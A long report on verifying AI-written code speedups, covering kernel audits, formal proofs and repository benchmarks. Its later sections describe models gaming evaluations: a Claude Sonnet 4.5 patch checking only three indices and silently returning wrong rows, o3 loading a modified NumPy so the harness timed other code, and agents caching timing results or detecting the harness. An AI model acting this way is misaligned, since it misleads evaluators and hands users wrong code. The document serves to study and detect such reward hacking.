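Most false accepts involved delegation. In the two main collections, 229 of the 268 candidates that failed the audit had delegated forbidden work. Only 4% to 10% of the candidates a harness accepted had wrong outputs. The ban on delegation was the auditors' own rule, like the NaN requirement in the first audit, so the 4% to 10% range is more relevant to an engineer who doesn't mind library calls.

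Another collection contains production Triton kernels from the benchmark TritonBench. Between 10% and 20% of its accepted kernels had wrong outputs, while 4% to 9% delegated work against the rules.

### Where the reviewers disagreed with the audit

The reviewers judged 120 of the 716 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts. With the reviewers' labels, the false-accept rates on the main collections fall from 56–71% to 44–52%. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals across the six harnesses run from about 29% to 57%.

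The audit flagged an estimated 96.4% of the candidates that the reviewers considered violations (its *sensitivity*), but passed only 62.6% of the acceptable ones (its *specificity*). Both figures exclude candidates without a verdict.

Specificity is low partly because the audit's verdict differed from the reviewers' in seven cases that depend on which library calls the rules permit, such as the Llama layer that runs mostly in cuBLAS. Other disagreements may come from mistakes in the audit or in the reviewers' judgments.

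The sampling method also affects the figure. Among the candidates with a verdict, the reviewers found 57 acceptable, of which the audit had passed 44 and failed 13. Unweighted, these counts give a specificity of 0.77. But Li and colleagues sampled about one in three of the candidates that passed the audit and only one in seven of those that failed, so each of the 13 disagreements must count about twice as much as each of the 44 agreements to represent the whole collection.

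### Why 147 candidates had no verdict

The audit can fail a candidate on one piece of evidence, but it can pass it only with evidence about the outputs, delegation and timing. Li and colleagues list 445 gaps in this evidence. The most common cause, with 132 gaps, was that the reference's fp32 and fp64 results differed too much to set a useful tolerance. Timeouts caused 51 gaps, and missing or invalid code caused another 51.

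In 49 cases, the audit couldn't match the candidate's weights to the reference's, so it couldn't compare the two programs fairly. The 445 gaps include some from candidates that failed for another reason, so they don't show how many of the 147 had each problem.

The audit also does not pass candidates on certain tasks where a matching output is almost no evidence that the code is correct. On one of these tasks, the correct answer is always zero, and a CUDA-L1 candidate returned a stored tensor of zeros. It passed all 16 output tests in one run. But when the reviewers created a new copy of the candidate, it returned no tensor, because the stored zeros did not exist yet.

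Of 19 candidates that had no verdict, the reviewers judged 8 to be defective and 8 to be acceptable, and couldn't classify the other 3. The missing verdicts therefore make the false-accept rates uncertain. The audit's rates for the main collections would range from 49% to 60% if all the undecided candidates that a harness accepted were acceptable, and from 62% to 75% if they were all defective.

### Timing and published speedups

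The audit found no timing violations among the 716 candidates, but its checks could have missed some. In tests with planted violations, it caught two candidates that altered the timer and missed one that hid work in another stream. The stream check measures the running time with and without waiting for all streams, and flags a candidate only if waiting makes the time at least three times as long. A candidate that hid half of its running time would only double the measured time, so the check would miss it. Even when the check flags a candidate, the audit withholds a pass instead of recording a violation.

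Li and colleagues also compared their measured speedups with published ones. In the two main collections, 132 candidates had both a published speedup and a usable local measurement. A measurement was usable only if the reference passed the A/A test. The median ratio of measured to published speedup was 0.935, so a typical claim of 1.20 would be measured as about 1.12. Differences in hardware and software could explain a gap of this size, so it isn't evidence that the developers exaggerated.

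Only 22 of the 132 candidates passed the audit, all of them from The AI CUDA Engineer. Of the other 110, 69 delegated forbidden work, 24 had wrong outputs and 17 had no verdict. The 22 that passed had a median measured speedup of 1.505, higher than their median published speedup of 1.146. Many of the candidates that failed may also be faster than the reference, but they use library calls that the audit forbids, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that the published speedups were mostly false.

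### Using the audit to choose code

Li and colleagues also tested what would happen if engineers used the audit to choose code. They took 232 tasks with five candidates each, three of them written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each harness, they delivered the first candidate that the harness accepted, or nothing if it rejected all five. For the audit, they delivered the fastest passing candidate with a reliable speedup, or the first passing candidate if none of those had a reliable speedup. Human reviewers then judged a delivery unsafe if its code had wrong outputs, undeclared delegation or dishonest timing.

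| Selected by | Tasks with a delivery | Judged unsafe | Other deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 14 (15.1%) | 79 |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 64 (35.0%) | 119 |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 73 (34.8%) | 137 |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 70 (40.5%) | 103 |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 52 (30.4%) | 119 |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 50 (29.9%) | 117 |
| The audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1 or 2 (1.6% to 3.2%) | 60 or 61 |

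The audit's figures are ranges because one of its deliveries had not been reviewed. The only delivery known to be unsafe was a CUDA-L1 candidate whose undeclared delegation the audit had missed.

The audit delivered almost no unsafe kernels, while KernelBench's harness delivered 64 that the reviewers called unsafe. But the harness also delivered about twice as many kernels that the reviewers did not call unsafe as the audit did. The audit left 170 tasks without a new kernel. An engineer who can keep using the reference for those tasks loses only a possible speedup, but the audit isn't enough for someone who needs a new kernel for every task.

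The low coverage was mostly due to missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 184 were eligible for delivery, 187 failed and 789 had no verdict. For 956 candidates, Li and colleagues relied on saved results from an earlier experiment that lacked some of the current checks, so a complete new run could raise or lower the coverage. It would also take time. In one part of the experiment, results were typically saved about 7.5 minutes apart for the audit and 77 seconds apart for the harnesses, although these gaps measure running time only indirectly.

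Even safe deliveries rarely had a proven speedup. Only 15 of the audit's 62 deliveries were timed reliably, and 6 of those were faster than the reference.

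## Can a proof replace tests?

A proof could show that a candidate is correct on every valid input, including the unusual ones that break many accepted kernels, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Ouyang and colleagues still chose tests for KernelBench, noting that no general method can decide whether two programs produce the same output for every input.

### Why kernels are easier than other programs

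This limit follows from the halting problem. Suppose a method could tell whether any two programs behave the same way. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P and then returns 0. This second program behaves the same as one that just returns 0 if and only if P finishes, so the method would also tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

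A method that handles only some programs can avoid the limit. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, point out that fast kernels usually have a simple structure. KernelBench's matrix multiplication task fixes the size of both matrices, so the loop in each thread runs exactly 131,072 times. The addresses a thread reads depend on its position in the grid, not on the numbers in the matrices. A tool can therefore write out each thread's work as a list of steps with no branches.

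Kernels that sort numbers or pick the largest few don't fit this pattern, because the result of one comparison determines what the kernel does next. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, present a method that allows such branches. So far they have used it to prove three simple implementations correct.

### What can be proved

The most basic guarantee is safety. Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, lists three faults that a safety proof rules out:

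- A thread reads or writes outside an array.
- Two threads use the same memory location at the same time and at least one of them writes to it, which is called a *data race*.
- Some threads wait at a barrier that others never reach.

A safe kernel can still compute the wrong result, for example by subtracting two numbers instead of adding them. But safety proofs find faults that tests often miss, because a race may change the output only when the threads run in certain orders. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports a race in FlashAttention-4 that never appeared in 17,760 test runs.

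A proof of *equivalence* shows that the candidate and the reference compute the same function. It can treat the values as exact real numbers or include the rounding of a format such as fp32. The earlier example of a reordered sum shows the difference:

| Order of addition | Real numbers | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,216 |
| 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 |

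The two programs are equivalent over the real numbers but not in fp32, so a proof that includes rounding couldn't show that one can replace the other. Driscoll and colleagues use real numbers because most fast kernels change the order of addition.

TensorLean is a verifier from Columbia University and the security company CertiK. It proves that a kernel is correct over the real numbers, calculates a separate limit on the rounding error, and checks that the output stays within a tolerance. Driscoll and colleagues doubt the value of such limits for reordered sums, because the worst-case error comes from contrived inputs and can be huge.

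### A proof for two softmax kernels

Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, compares kernels in PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's compilers translate CUDA into. One of their examples is a softmax over four numbers, x₀ to x₃. In the simple version, each of four threads stores one exponential in shared memory and waits at a barrier. Each thread then adds up all four exponentials and divides its own by the total.

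Volta runs this kernel with symbols in place of numbers and records which thread uses each memory location. Without the barrier, it would report a race, because thread 0 could read the second exponential before thread 1 had written it. With the barrier there is no race, and Driscoll and colleagues have proved that every possible order of the threads then gives the same result. Volta therefore needs to try only one order. The first output is

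y₀ = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

The second version, which FlashAttention uses, reads the numbers one at a time. It keeps the largest number so far and a running total, and rescales the total whenever a larger number appears. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the largest of the first two, three and four numbers, the final total is

d = ((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) · exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) · exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)

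and the first output is exp(x₀ − M₃) / d.

To compare the two outputs, Volta uses the rule exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b). M₁ and M₂ cancel, which leaves

d = exp(−M₃) · (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

The numerator is exp(−M₃) · exp(x₀), so the factor exp(−M₃) cancels too and the two outputs are equal. The same steps work for the other three outputs.

The formulas are much longer for full-size attention kernels. Volta took about two and a half minutes to check each of three FlashAttention kernels, while Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, failed to check even one output element from any of them.

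However, the proof ignores overflow. The simple version overflows on large inputs because it doesn't subtract the largest number first. If it were the candidate and the second version were the reference, Volta would still report them as equivalent, but a single test with the number 100 would find the fault.

Volta also checks only the first block of threads and assumes the others behave the same way. A candidate could pass even if every other block did nothing. Volta could check each block separately, but this would take much longer for large kernels.

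### Results from five verifiers

Only four of the kernels that Volta verified came from language models: a convolution and three matrix multiplications. The rest came from tutorials or a compiler, or were versions of attention.

*ProofWright* (2025) describes a system in which a language model annotates a CUDA kernel with the memory each thread may use. An existing tool called VerCors then uses these annotations to check that the kernel is safe. The system also tries to prove equivalence in a separate step.

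*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses VerCors in the same way but includes fp32 rounding in the equivalence proof. The equivalence proofs are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The system rejected a ReLU kernel from Claude Opus 5 because it returned −0 instead of +0 for an input of −0. It also rejected five softmax kernels from GPT-5.6 Terra because they ignored NaNs that the reference passes on.

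LARK, from Zhang, Nie and colleagues, also uses Lean, but its proofs are over the real numbers. It first proves that the kernel has no data races. An agent then groups the kernel's low-level instructions into larger segments and proves that the grouping doesn't change the kernel's behavior. Finally, agents prove that the segments compute the same result as the PyTorch reference. To test LARK, Zhang, Nie and colleagues made 42 faulty versions of verified kernels, and LARK rejected them all.

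With TensorLean, a developer writes a short mathematical specification, and the tool proves that the compiled kernel meets it. TensorLean's developers tested it on widely used libraries such as FlashAttention and DeepGEMM. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Columbia et CertiK présentent TensorLean* (2026) reports a maximum running time of 50 minutes and says that one proof can cover many input sizes, while equivalence checkers usually handle one at a time.

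| System | What it proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | 26 comparisons, a few of them between a kernel and itself | Under 3 minutes each |
| *ProofWright* | KernelBench Level 1: safety for up to 74% of kernels, equivalence for 14% | About 3 minutes per kernel |
| Browne and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 30 KernelBench tasks: equivalence on 30, safety on 23, both on 22 | 9 hours in total |
| Browne and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Terra | The same tasks: equivalence on 18, safety on 23, both on 11 | 14 hours in total |
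| LARK, with GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX | 315 million input tokens per proof |
| LARK, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 fused kernels in PTX | 107 million input tokens per proof |
| TensorLean | 83 of 149 kernels and configurations | Median of about 10 minutes, plus writing the specification |

The success rates aren't comparable, because each project chose different kernels. Browne and colleagues, for example, selected tasks that their tool could translate. The projects also measured different work, since Volta's times don't include writing a proof with a language model.

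Proving every one of thousands of candidates in a search would be impractical at LARK's cost. A developer could use tests during the search and attempt a proof only for the selected candidate.

### When a proof fails

A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that the kernel is wrong. Claude Opus 5 wrote another version of its ReLU kernel that matched the reference on every input, but Browne and colleagues' system rejected it because the prover couldn't show that the two forms were equal. LARK failed to prove one of the 12 single-operation kernels, a type of convolution, with any of the four models that tried, as each attempt ran out of turns or money.

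LARK can also reject a kernel because of a harmless race. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested ten kernels from published libraries and verified nine. In the tenth, a softmax kernel, one thread reads a value while another is writing it, but the kernel then discards that value, so the output is still correct.

TensorLean's failures were more informative. The 66 cases it couldn't prove led its developers to 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention.

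### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof depends on a *specification*, a precise statement of what the kernel should do. TensorLean's specifications total 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel code, so people have much less to review. But an error in a specification can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. In LARK, an agent translates the PyTorch reference into Lean before any kernel arrives. No proof covers this translation, so Zhang, Nie and colleagues test it against the original.

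The verifier also has to translate the candidate's code correctly, or the proof will be about a different program. *ProofWright* uses a language model for this step in its equivalence proofs. Browne and colleagues replaced the model with a fixed translator that people can inspect, but it supports only part of CUDA. LARK translates its version back into code and requires every byte to match the original. Even so, nine of its ten library kernels had changes that affected their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the results for those nine apply to the altered versions.

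The proofs also assume that their description of the chip is accurate. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found small differences between published descriptions of NVIDIA's matrix units and the actual hardware. Zhang, Nie and colleagues test their description of each operation against a real GPU using random inputs. The proofs therefore depend on tests, but the tests cover a fixed list of operations instead of every new kernel. LARK's model of the chip also has unlimited memory, so its proofs don't show that a kernel accesses memory only within its arrays.

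Browne and colleagues don't model how a GPU rounds exponentials. They assume that the kernel and the reference call the same exponential function, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. Their specification also fixes the order of addition in a matrix multiplication. PyTorch's library may use a different order, so a kernel that has been proved correct can still differ from PyTorch in the last digits.

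Compilers can introduce errors too. TensorLean's 38 bugs include two where a compiler produced the wrong code, and a proof about the original source would have missed them. Verifying PTX catches such errors, but the proof doesn't cover the step where NVIDIA's software translates the PTX into machine code.

The proof checker itself can be faulty. After AI agents helped expose flaws in Lean's checker in August 2026, its developers added four independent checkers, and users can now run the same proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* traces a memory error in a verified version of zlib, a compression library, to the software that runs Lean programs.

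Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. LARK and the system by Browne and colleagues both check which assumptions each proof uses, so that an agent can't add its own.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof of equivalence doesn't show how fast the code is. The simple loop from the start is probably the easiest matrix multiplication to verify, but it is also slow. The harness still has to time the candidate and protect the timer.

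A proof of equivalence also does not rule out forbidden library calls, because a candidate that calls the same library routine as the reference is equivalent to it.

The code around the kernel can also make the proof irrelevant. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut included a real ReLU kernel, which a verifier might have proved correct, but the surrounding code skipped it during the test. A harness could prevent this by launching the verified kernel directly, with the inputs and output memory that the proof assumes.

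Finally, the task may not describe what users need. On the three KernelBench tasks where the correct output is always zero, a verifier should accept a kernel that just writes zeros. A proof that includes rounding can also be stricter than users need, because requiring identical fp32 results would exclude many of the kernels that Wang and colleagues put into real models with little effect on accuracy.

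## How are speedups to ordinary programs and whole repositories verified?

Most of the code that engineers want to speed up is ordinary software that runs on CPUs, such as the data-analysis library pandas. For this software, the candidate is usually a *patch*, a set of edits to a project's *repository* (its full collection of files), and the reference is the same project before the patch. Harnesses mostly check correctness with *unit tests*, short programs that call a function with a fixed input and check the result. Many of these tests need no tolerance because the right answer is often exact, such as a sorted list or a piece of text. The speed target is often a patch that a human expert wrote for the same problem.

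### Timing programs in a simulator

An early benchmark, PIE, used much smaller programs. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs from programming competitions. Each pair has a slower and a faster solution to the same problem by the same person.

Ordinary timing can show speedups that don't exist. "Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits" timed 500 programs against identical copies on a real machine. The average speedup should have been 1, but it was 1.12, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. The paper therefore uses gem5, a detailed processor simulator that calculates how long each program would take. The same program with the same input gets the same time on every run, so any difference in time between two programs comes from their code.

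The result applies only to the simulated processor, and a different program may be faster on a real chip. Simulation is also far slower than running the program directly. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulation doesn't scale to large projects, so it and the other repository benchmarks time code on real machines and have to allow for noise in the timings.

### Benchmarks built from expert patches

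These benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real projects. They give an agent the code as it was before an expert sped it up, then compare the agent's patch with the expert's.

GSO has 102 such tasks from ten projects. A language model searched for changes that improved speed and wrote performance tests for them, and people reviewed the results. Each test times a realistic workload and checks that the output matches the original code's. The agent gets one test, but the harness runs all of them. A patch succeeds if every output is correct and the patched code is at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

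To combine n tests into one speed, Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the expert version's running time on test i divided by the agent version's. The harmonic mean keeps a very large speedup on one test from hiding a slowdown on another. If an agent's code is a thousand times as fast as the expert's on one test and a tenth as fast on another, the geometric mean is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2.

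*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit by dividing the speedup of the agent's patch by the speedup of the expert's. A patch with a speedup of 1.2 scores 0.24 if the expert's was 5. The benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python projects. For each task, the harness runs the project's own unit tests that exercise the code the expert changed, about 54,000 tests on average. It measures speed on a separate workload that people wrote for the task.

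*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140 tasks and uses unit tests to check both correctness and speed. It runs each test 20 times before and after the patch and discards outliers. It then shortens the original times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until a statistical test no longer finds the patched version faster. The score is the last percentage that passes, so a gain that could easily be noise gets no credit. If the original takes 1 second and the patched version takes 0.8, with little variation, the score is about 19%.

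*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 54 tasks from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. An agent's patch matches the expert's if its speed is within 5% of the expert's, and beats it if it is more than 5% faster.

AlgoTune has 154 tasks in areas such as compression and encryption but no expert patches. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, AlgoTune times each program against an implementation from an established library such as SciPy. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its speedups. If a model achieved no speedup on 153 tasks and used a shortcut to appear a thousand times faster on the last one, it would score only 1.007.

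*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 tasks from 30 GPU projects. Most check whether a patch passes the project's tests, and a small subset also measures speed.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | A leading result |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | 41%, Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) |
| SWE-fficiency | Average share of the expert's speedup | 0.225, Claude Opus 4.5 (April 2026) |
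| SWE-Perf | Average gain in running time | 2.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet; experts 10.9% (July 2025) |
| ISO-Bench, vLLM tasks | Share with the right target and at least similar speed to the expert | 46%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2026) |
| ISO-Bench, SGLang tasks | The same | 87%, TRAE-Agent with GPT-5 (February 2026) |
| SWE-GPU-Bench | Share of tasks that pass the project's tests | 58.3%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |

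The best GSO score was below 5% in May 2025, so results from early 2026 are weak evidence about current agents. The SWE-GPU-Bench figure is recent, but most of the tasks it covers don't measure speed.

The expert patches are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that this was unlikely to be a problem for GSO because scores were low. That argument is weaker now that scores are much higher. A remembered patch still makes the software faster, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the improvement itself.

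### Does the expert's patch stay faster?

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the expert patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They counted how many patches were faster than the original code in all 12 runs, and how many also met the rule the benchmark's developers had used to select tasks.

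| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert patch faster in every run | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Selection rule met in every run | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54% | −0.03% | −56% |

One bad run out of 12 disqualifies a task, which is a strict standard. GSO's rule also requires most tests to show a speedup of at least 1.2, so many of its disqualified patches still make the code faster. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that the typical gain was close to zero, even though its times varied less between runs than those of the other two benchmarks. Chen, Sun and colleagues think this is probably because ordinary unit tests don't put enough load on the code that the expert improved.

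Ma and colleagues found that SWE-fficiency scores varied by less than 0.5% between repeated measurements. Those measurements used one type of machine, so they couldn't show whether a speedup would hold on another processor.

SWE-fficiency's score also depends heavily on a few failures. A patch that fails its tests counts as no change, so if the expert made the code 500 times faster, the agent's score for that task is 1/500. In the harmonic mean, that one failure weighs as much as 500 tasks on which the agent equals the expert. A single task accounted for a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score, which was 0.225 even though 43% of the model's patches were faster than the expert's. When Chen, Sun and colleagues limited the penalty for any one task, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first among eight models, with a score of 0.952.

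Matching the expert is also becoming a less demanding target. Across ten public sets of results, at least one agent equalled or beat the expert on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every replay. This is partly because picking the best of ten patches favours the agents, and partly because the expert's patch only had to be a useful improvement for the project to accept it, not the fastest possible.

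### Patches that fit the test

If the exact workload to be timed is known in advance, an agent can write code that is fast only on that workload. The benchmarks use different safeguards against this.

GSO's extra performance tests use inputs that the agent hasn't seen. They caught a patch from OpenAI's o4-mini that sped up a NumPy text function only when its input arrays had matching shapes. GSO's instructions, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, also tell agents not to tune their code to the example they are given. He et al. name the functions to improve but withhold the tests, because an agent that saw the tests could delete every feature the tests don't use.

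SWE-fficiency agents see the workload used to score them, and the unit tests have to catch anything their patches break. Ma and colleagues found patches that assumed the workload's exact array shapes. One patch made a pandas function return its input unchanged, much like the ReLU shortcut on KernelBench. Other agents saved results between timing runs or inspected the call stack to detect the harness, so Ma and colleagues added checks that reject both.

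In ISO-Bench, a language model compares each patch with the expert's and judges whether it addresses the right bottleneck. Nangia and colleagues call a fast patch that changes unrelated code a "lucky win". Of Claude Code's 15 SGLang patches, 7 were fast enough, but 3 of those were lucky wins. The label can be unfair, because a speedup in another part of the program is still useful if the output remains correct. Nangia and colleagues also haven't compared the model's judgments with human ones.

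A separate test checks whether fast patches still produce correct answers, by running a language model with the patched software and measuring its accuracy. One patch made the model Bamba-9B as fast as the expert's version did, but accuracy fell from 32% to 0%. The patch had replaced the actual tensor dimensions with fixed numbers, so the model produced meaningless output. The judge had also flagged the patch for changing unrelated code.

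### A shortcut that checked three numbers

One GSO task involves selecting rows from a large table. If the requested row numbers are consecutive, the software can take one continuous slice, which is about 100 times as fast as collecting the rows individually. The expert's patch reads the whole list of row numbers once to check that they are consecutive.

*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced this check with one that reads only the first, middle and last numbers. For the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, it works like this:

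1. The list has five numbers and starts at 0, so a consecutive list would end at 4. It does.
2. The middle number of a consecutive list would be 2. It is.
3. The code concludes that the list is consecutive and returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The user asked for row 7 and got row 3, with no error message. GSO's tests missed this because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists. The check handles the first two kinds correctly, and a random list almost never has the right numbers in all three positions. For random rows from a table of a million, the chance is roughly one in a trillion, so more random tests wouldn't help. Swapping two numbers outside those positions in a consecutive list would expose the fault.

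GSO's HackDetector caught the patch after it passed the tests. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and criteria for judging them. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. Comparing the two patches is useful here because only the expert's code reads the whole list.

The detector also flagged these patches:

- OpenAI's o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file made the tests load a different copy of NumPy, which o3 had modified, so the harness never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.
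- GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of all 65,536 possible fp16 results. The table is fast, but the replacement drops other features of the original function.
- A Gemini model sped up the data-validation library Pydantic by deleting the code that registers new data types. Programs could then no longer save objects of some of those types to a file, and no GSO test tried to.

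Such verdicts can be debatable. The second patch, for example, uses a lookup table, which is a legitimate technique. The developers acknowledge that the boundary is often unclear. They tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the cases it flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but doesn't show which cases it misses.

As reported earlier, 18% of attempts were shortcuts that passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% also reached 95% of the expert's speed, because most of the shortcuts were too crude. Even so, removing the flagged patches from GSO's scores moved o3 from second to sixth place.

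*EvilGenie* (2025) supports using a language model as a reviewer. On ordinary programming problems where agents could easily cheat, the reviewer was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests were more useful on KernelBench, where some shortcuts depended on the range of the input values.

### How Google confirmed AlphaEvolve's speedups

AlphaEvolve's evaluators can save time by running slower tests only on programs that pass the faster ones. Google's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve describes how engineers confirmed the results before using them.

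In a search for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a simulator evaluated candidate rules by replaying past workloads. Engineers tested the winning rule on more recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it. Measurements across the data centres matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

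Google collected input shapes from real use of the matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve used half of them in its search, and Google kept the other half to evaluate the result. AlphaEvolve could change only the rule that divides the matrices into blocks. A bad rule would make the kernel slower, but it would still multiply the matrices, so there was less to verify than with newly written code.

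AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster by editing its compiled code. Throughout the search, the evaluator compared the edited code's outputs with those of the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Customers of the cloud version have to arrange final checks like these themselves.

### Which checks carry over from kernels

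Hidden inputs, repeated timing and protection against stored answers work for repositories much as they do for kernels. The old version of the project can also serve as a reference for any input, so a harness could generate new inputs and compare the outputs of the old and new versions, as kernel testers do. For kernels inside scientific software, *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also checks the output of the whole program, which can expose a kernel that works alone but fails when the rest of the program uses it.

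Comparing outputs checks less of a repository's behavior than of a kernel's. A kernel fills in a tensor, while a library function may also change files, register data types or affect other functions. The Pydantic patch, for example, broke something that the timed operation never returned. A project's unit tests cover only the effects that its developers thought to test.

Ordinary programs also have no simple equivalent of the hardware limit. A tester can count the operations in a matrix multiplication, but can't determine the minimum work needed to process an arbitrary table in pandas. A speedup far above the expert's is a reason to read the code, though it may be real. On one GSO task, o4-mini beat the expert's method by changing an image reader to load only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame.

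The ban on delegation mostly no longer applies, because calling a faster library is normal engineering. Instead, the harness has to confirm that it is running the project under test. In o3's case, checking which copy of NumPy Python had loaded would have exposed the trick.

Other people have to maintain the code in a repository, so a patch's maintainability also matters, whereas it matters little in kernel benchmarks. Ma and colleagues found that agents often added caches shared across a whole module or replaced functions while the program was running, whereas experts made smaller changes that were easier to maintain. A project's maintainers could reject the agents' patches even if they pass every unit test and get full credit for speed.
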